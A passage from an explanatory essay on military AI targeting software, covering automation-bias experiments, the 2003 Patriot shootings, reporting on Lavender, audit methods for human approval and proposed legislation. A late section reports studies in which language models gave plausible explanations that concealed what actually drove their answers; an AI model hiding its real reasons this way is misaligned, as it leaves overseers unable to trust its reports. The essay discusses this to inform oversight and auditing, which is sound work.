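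Speed is the main argument against that conclusion. Sari would allow complete delegation in some circumstances, when human checks would destroy most of the military advantage and the machine is good enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues, however, that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking can't use the lack of time as an excuse. A command that allows two minutes per target because it wants 55 strikes before dawn has a much weaker case for delegation than the crew of a ship under missile attack, who didn't choose their deadline.

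The case for keeping a judgment with people is strongest for proportionality. Sari reports almost universal agreement that current AI can't make the judgments of context and value that this rule requires. The invented system drops targets whose expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, but it doesn't weigh that harm against the value of the particular target. A strike within the limit could still be unlawful if it would achieve very little.

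One solution Sari discusses for autonomous weapons is to program them to break off an attack whenever civilians may be at risk, which makes them less useful. Planning software could lose less of its usefulness by sending every target with expected civilian harm to a more senior officer with more time, and leaving the rest in the faster queue. That would work only if the estimates of civilian harm were reliable enough to put targets in the right queue.

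### Should policy or statute draw the line?

The main argument for leaving the line to Department of Defense policy is that the line changes with how a system is used. Blanchard and Bruun suggest that the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support may have to be "dynamic or use-case specific", because one system can be either, depending on its configuration and orders. Officials can write different rules for different uses and correct them after an exercise goes badly. They can also account for classified details that Congress couldn't put in a public law.

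Technological change strengthens this argument. Sari expects machines to take over more of the work of selecting and verifying targets, and warns that rules written today may quickly become outdated. A drafting mistake would also last longer in a statute. For example, the "or" in Schiff's definition might make it cover far more missiles than anyone intended.

One argument for defining decision support in statute is that the Defense Department benefits from a broad definition. It wants to use the software, often quickly, and under its own policy it would also decide whether the software was only decision support. An official could move a system out of the stricter category by adding an approval button. Only Congress could change a statutory definition, and its members would normally have to do so in public.

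The dispute with Anthropic is another argument for legislation. The department holds that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits. That is a reasonable position for an elected government, but it offers little protection if the law doesn't define when software has taken over a choice.

The best solution is probably to divide the work between Congress and the department. Congress could pass a law covering any software that nominates, discards or ranks particular targets, or matches weapons to them. The law could require a named person with the authority to refuse, who can see the evidence and the main alternatives, and another named person responsible for the settings. The department could decide how strict the tests should be, according to the harm an error might cause. This law would cover all four functions of the hypothetical system but not the weather forecast. It would cover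 the fuel program only if the program began cancelling particular strikes.

A minimum review time would be the hardest requirement to write into a statute, because two minutes may be enough for a tank in open desert but far too little for an apartment block. Congress could reasonably let the department set the minimum for each kind of target, but require it to report those minimums and how often commanders went below them.

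## Does approving a machine's target count as human judgment, and how could anyone tell?

An officer who approves every target on a screen may have checked each one and agreed with it, or may have checked nothing, and the record looks the same either way. The difference is whether the officer would have refused a wrong target. Researchers can measure how often people refuse wrong ones, at least in experiments.

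### Aircraft, drones and dilemmas

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

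People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting. But these figures count every switch, including switches to the right answer, so they are only indirect evidence of automation bias.

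Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, against 9.0% for the public. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the study's adjusted estimates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

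The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging, because an officer should trust a proven tool more than an unproven one.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates the problem because the figure seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and advice in four-ninths of them, gives about 524).

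It is unclear how far the cadets' training explains their results. They were better at the task from the start: they got 77% of practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this, but cadets and civilians differ in other ways, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

People did much worse in a task where they couldn't check the answer. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 people play a drone operator. Each player saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the player had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the player chose whether to fire a missile.

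The robot's advice was random, though the players didn't know that. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, they still changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

The cadets could compare the picture with a guide to the aircraft's features, whereas the drone players had only a fading memory. This is probably a large part of the explanation, though the two studies also differ in other ways. An officer with a recent picture and time to study it is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a location and a confidence score is more like the drone players.

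Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime choice with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians, and 48% of the cadets changed their answer. Nearly all of those cadets changed it again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians.

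The robot's advice and the human's had almost the same effect on the cadets. There was no control group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the result is still a reason to be cautious about software that advises on whether a strike is proportionate, especially since one program could give the same advice to every headquarters.

### Do experience and warnings help?

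Medicine has better evidence on experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

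Telling people that the software makes mistakes is not enough either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by their mix of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of image. Participants misclassified 4% of those images when working alone, 35% with the AI's advice, and 32% with the advice and a warning about errors. The House bill's training on overconfidence in AI would therefore need to include practice at catching mistakes, since just telling trainees that AI can be wrong would probably achieve little.

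Tiredness adds to the problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* tested people on detecting undersea threats using automatic cues. The cues didn't improve performance when people were alert. When people were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying if tired people are approving targets.

Language models may be especially persuasive because they write fluently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. These medical studies don't show how often a trained targeting officer would make the same mistake, but they make it hard to assume that expertise is enough protection.

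### When the machine is right

People can also do harm by ignoring correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, AI feedback would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. For the students in the study, who were more easily misled, the threshold would be about 42%. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) similarly found that 35 medical providers made more correct decisions in simulated emergencies with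 both information and recommendations from an AI than with no AI support.

The US Air Force has reported even larger gains in planning. In one trial, according to Breaking Defense (2026), people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable. The AI tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. In an earlier trial, machines took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*.

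These results strongly support using the software, but they measure the quality of its plans, not whether an officer would notice a bad one. Bad plans may become harder to notice as the software improves. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation errors with tools that are consistently accurate than with tools whose accuracy varies.

Suppose an old tool gets 20 targets in 100 wrong and officers catch 15 of those errors, so five get through. A new tool gets four wrong, but the officers trust it more and catch one, so three get through. The new tool is clearly better, even though the officers' catch rate has fallen from 75% to 25%. But the legal duty to verify each target stays the same as the software improves.

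Human review sometimes catches serious mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher and critic of military AI, described one such case to Democracy Now!, from an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted messages. A model had confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list, but someone caught the error. Khlaaf doubts that reviewers under time pressure would always catch such errors.

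### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, which the software had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew accepted the classification and fired.

The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate extra step. Days later another battery's software misidentified a US Navy jet as an incoming missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either did not know or had forgotten that this order would make the system fire automatically.

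The extra step failed because the person taking it didn't realise it was the decision to fire. Planning software could cause a similar misunderstanding. An officer might click "accept" to mean that a target deserves a closer look, while the next team takes the click as confirmation that someone has already checked it.

The operator in the Tornado case also had little time, though accounts differ on how much. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it was less than ten seconds. The British military inquiry put it at about a minute, and found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the inquiry was right, a few more seconds might not have saved the Tornado.

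### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, cited six Israeli intelligence officers in reporting that Israel had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine reported that the check was mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

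Kahn and colleagues consider the claim that the checks took seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. They make the point in a footnote to a study about something else, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Israel has not published records showing how long the checks took or what they involved.

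Both accounts could be partly true. Commanders may have chosen how certain the system had to be, leaving the officers who reviewed its output with little to decide. If the officers checked only whether the target was a man, spending longer on the check would not have helped, because it could not reveal that the system had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second decision time for autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that have to respond immediately would be exempt.

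The group says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds. It calls five seconds a lower bound and does not claim that five seconds guarantees meaningful oversight.

The evidence for these numbers comes partly from driving research. In a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people watched short animated clips of traffic and then placed the cars from memory. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off after roughly seven to twelve seconds, but they were still getting better at judging the cars' speeds at 20 seconds. Remembering where cars were is much easier than judging whether a building is a barracks. The group also cites a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe, a task closer to choosing a target but still narrower.

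The proposal would probably not have applied to the Patriot batteries that the group uses to argue for it, because they are time-critical defensive systems. It would apply more naturally to an attack drone that has found a possible target and can wait for an answer.

A five-second minimum per target would do almost nothing for planning software. The officer in the invented case had two hours for 60 targets, or two minutes each, but could meet the minimum and approve all 60 in five minutes.

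The rule may be valuable mainly because it makes human approval the default for autonomous weapons, so that someone has to justify removing that approval. This aim is reasonable but does not depend on the number five.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and two other groups propose a better standard for planning. In a letter to the armed services committees, they ask that a person approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is harder to enforce because it doesn't say how much is enough, but tests could help determine that. If analysts caught 40% of wrong targets with 30 seconds for each, 75% with two minutes and 78% with ten minutes, two minutes would be a sensible minimum for that kind of target. Catching more would require better evidence or a second analyst.

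### What could an audit look for?

Human Rights Watch has called on governments to develop common practices for auditing military AI and reviewing operations afterwards. The rate at which people reject the software's proposals is the easiest figure to audit, but it is easy to misread.

In the invented case, the officer rejected five of 60 targets when 12 were wrong. On average, one of those five would be wrong if the officer chose them at random, and all five would be if the officer chose well. The rejection rate is 8% either way, so auditors also need to know which targets the officer rejected and whether the reasons were sound. A rate near zero over thousands of targets is a good reason to investigate, but it could mean that the software is excellent.

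A quota for rejections would make things worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people who were worried about how others saw them followed AI advice less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. They knew the advice was 85% accurate but rejected it in favour of their own answers, which were right about a quarter of the time. Officers who knew that auditors counted rejections might refuse good targets to look independent.

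Time per decision is more useful, especially when it is very short, because nobody can read a target file in three seconds. But an average of two minutes per target could mean that an officer spent ten seconds on each of 50 tanks in open desert and about 11 minutes on each of ten buildings in a town. That is probably better than spending two minutes on every target, so auditors should check whether the officer spent longer on the harder cases. A long time proves little by itself, since the officer may have been doing something else.

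A log can also record what the officer opened, such as the latest satellite picture or the list of nearby civilian sites. This would show if nobody checked the picture, but an officer who opened it may still have looked only at what the software had highlighted. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a way to test for this. Researchers shuffled a computer's ranked list of possible fingerprint matches before giving it to examiners, who then spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Testers could shuffle a target list in an exercise and see whether approvals depend on the evidence or the ranking.

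Showing people more evidence can also make them more trusting. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of a study that found that trust in military AI varies with the stakes and the information on the screen. A reader who summarised the study in a comment said that people generally trusted AI targeting advice more when they could see more about its inputs. That trust is useful if the inputs are sound, but a neat display of an out-of-date record could make a mistake more convincing.

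The most direct test is to add wrong targets to the list, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and count how many the officers catch. Airports already test security screeners this way, with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener spots them.

Planting errors is a better test of a command's review process than of an individual officer, because a few errors are too small a sample to measure one person's detection rate precisely. An officer who catches 18 of 20 has a measured rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If a whole team's pooled results are 180 out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

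Planted errors are safest in exercises, but people may be more careful there than they would be ten days into a war. Using them in real operations would give a more accurate result, but the system would have to intercept every fake target before an order went out, and a failure could be catastrophic. The fakes would also take up officers' time, so a command might plant only a few each week.

All these records cover only the targets an officer sees. Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed anything. Even a perfect record of 60 careful approvals would not show whether the software had left out a safer target. To check, a second analyst could review a random sample of the objects the software discarded, or testers could mix some of them into the officer's list without identifying them.

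The same approach would help show whether the officer has an independent opinion. Both aircraft studies asked people for their own answer before giving them advice, so the researchers could see who changed their mind. A command can't easily do that for every target, because putting a target on the screen already recommends it. But it could give officers a mixed sample of approved and discarded objects, without the software's scores, and compare their choices with the software's.

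This can show whether officers in a given job, with given software and a given workload, usually catch the software's mistakes, but it can't prove that an officer thought properly about one particular strike. If officers catch almost none of the mistakes, their approvals are a poor safeguard, even if the law treats each one as a human decision.

### Can a model explain its own recommendation?

The Senate committee's bill would require systems to keep records of their "decision logic". Engineers can often find the exact rule that produced a result in older software. But a language model's record would probably consist of its written reasons, which research suggests can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

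In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", even when it was wrong. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

Newer models that reason at length before answering had a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more accurate.

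Those models are old, and current ones may have quite different rates. The department would have to run this kind of test on each model it used for targeting.

Suppose a model ranks a building highly because an old note calls it a suspected headquarters, but the model's explanation mentions three military trucks in the courtyard. An officer checks the picture, sees the trucks and approves the target. The officer has confirmed that the trucks are there but hasn't examined the note that produced the ranking, and that note might be ten years out of date.

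The explanation is still worth keeping, because the officer can check whether the trucks are there and whether they are enough to justify an attack. But an investigator should treat it as a set of claims about the target and use other records to find out what the software did. The most useful are records of the exact inputs, the model version, the settings, the output and what each person did next.

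With those records, investigators could run the model again without the old note. If the building dropped from 5th to 300th, the note was probably decisive. They would need to repeat the test several times, because a model can produce different rankings from the same inputs. They would also need to remove related inputs along with the note, since a second report copied from it could keep the building near the top.

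Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to demonstrate "explainability" before they win a contract, but a convincing written explanation should not be enough to pass. The group also proposes a compulsory document listing a model's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses, which would probably help officers more. The group reports that Maven's image recognition, trained on data gathered in Afghanistan, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until staff added local satellite pictures. An officer who knew about that gap in the training data would have had good reason to check the software's output, whatever explanation came with it.

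Rerunning a model also requires the department to keep a working copy. That will be harder if it replaces its models every few months, as the House bill's 30-day objective could encourage, and if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.
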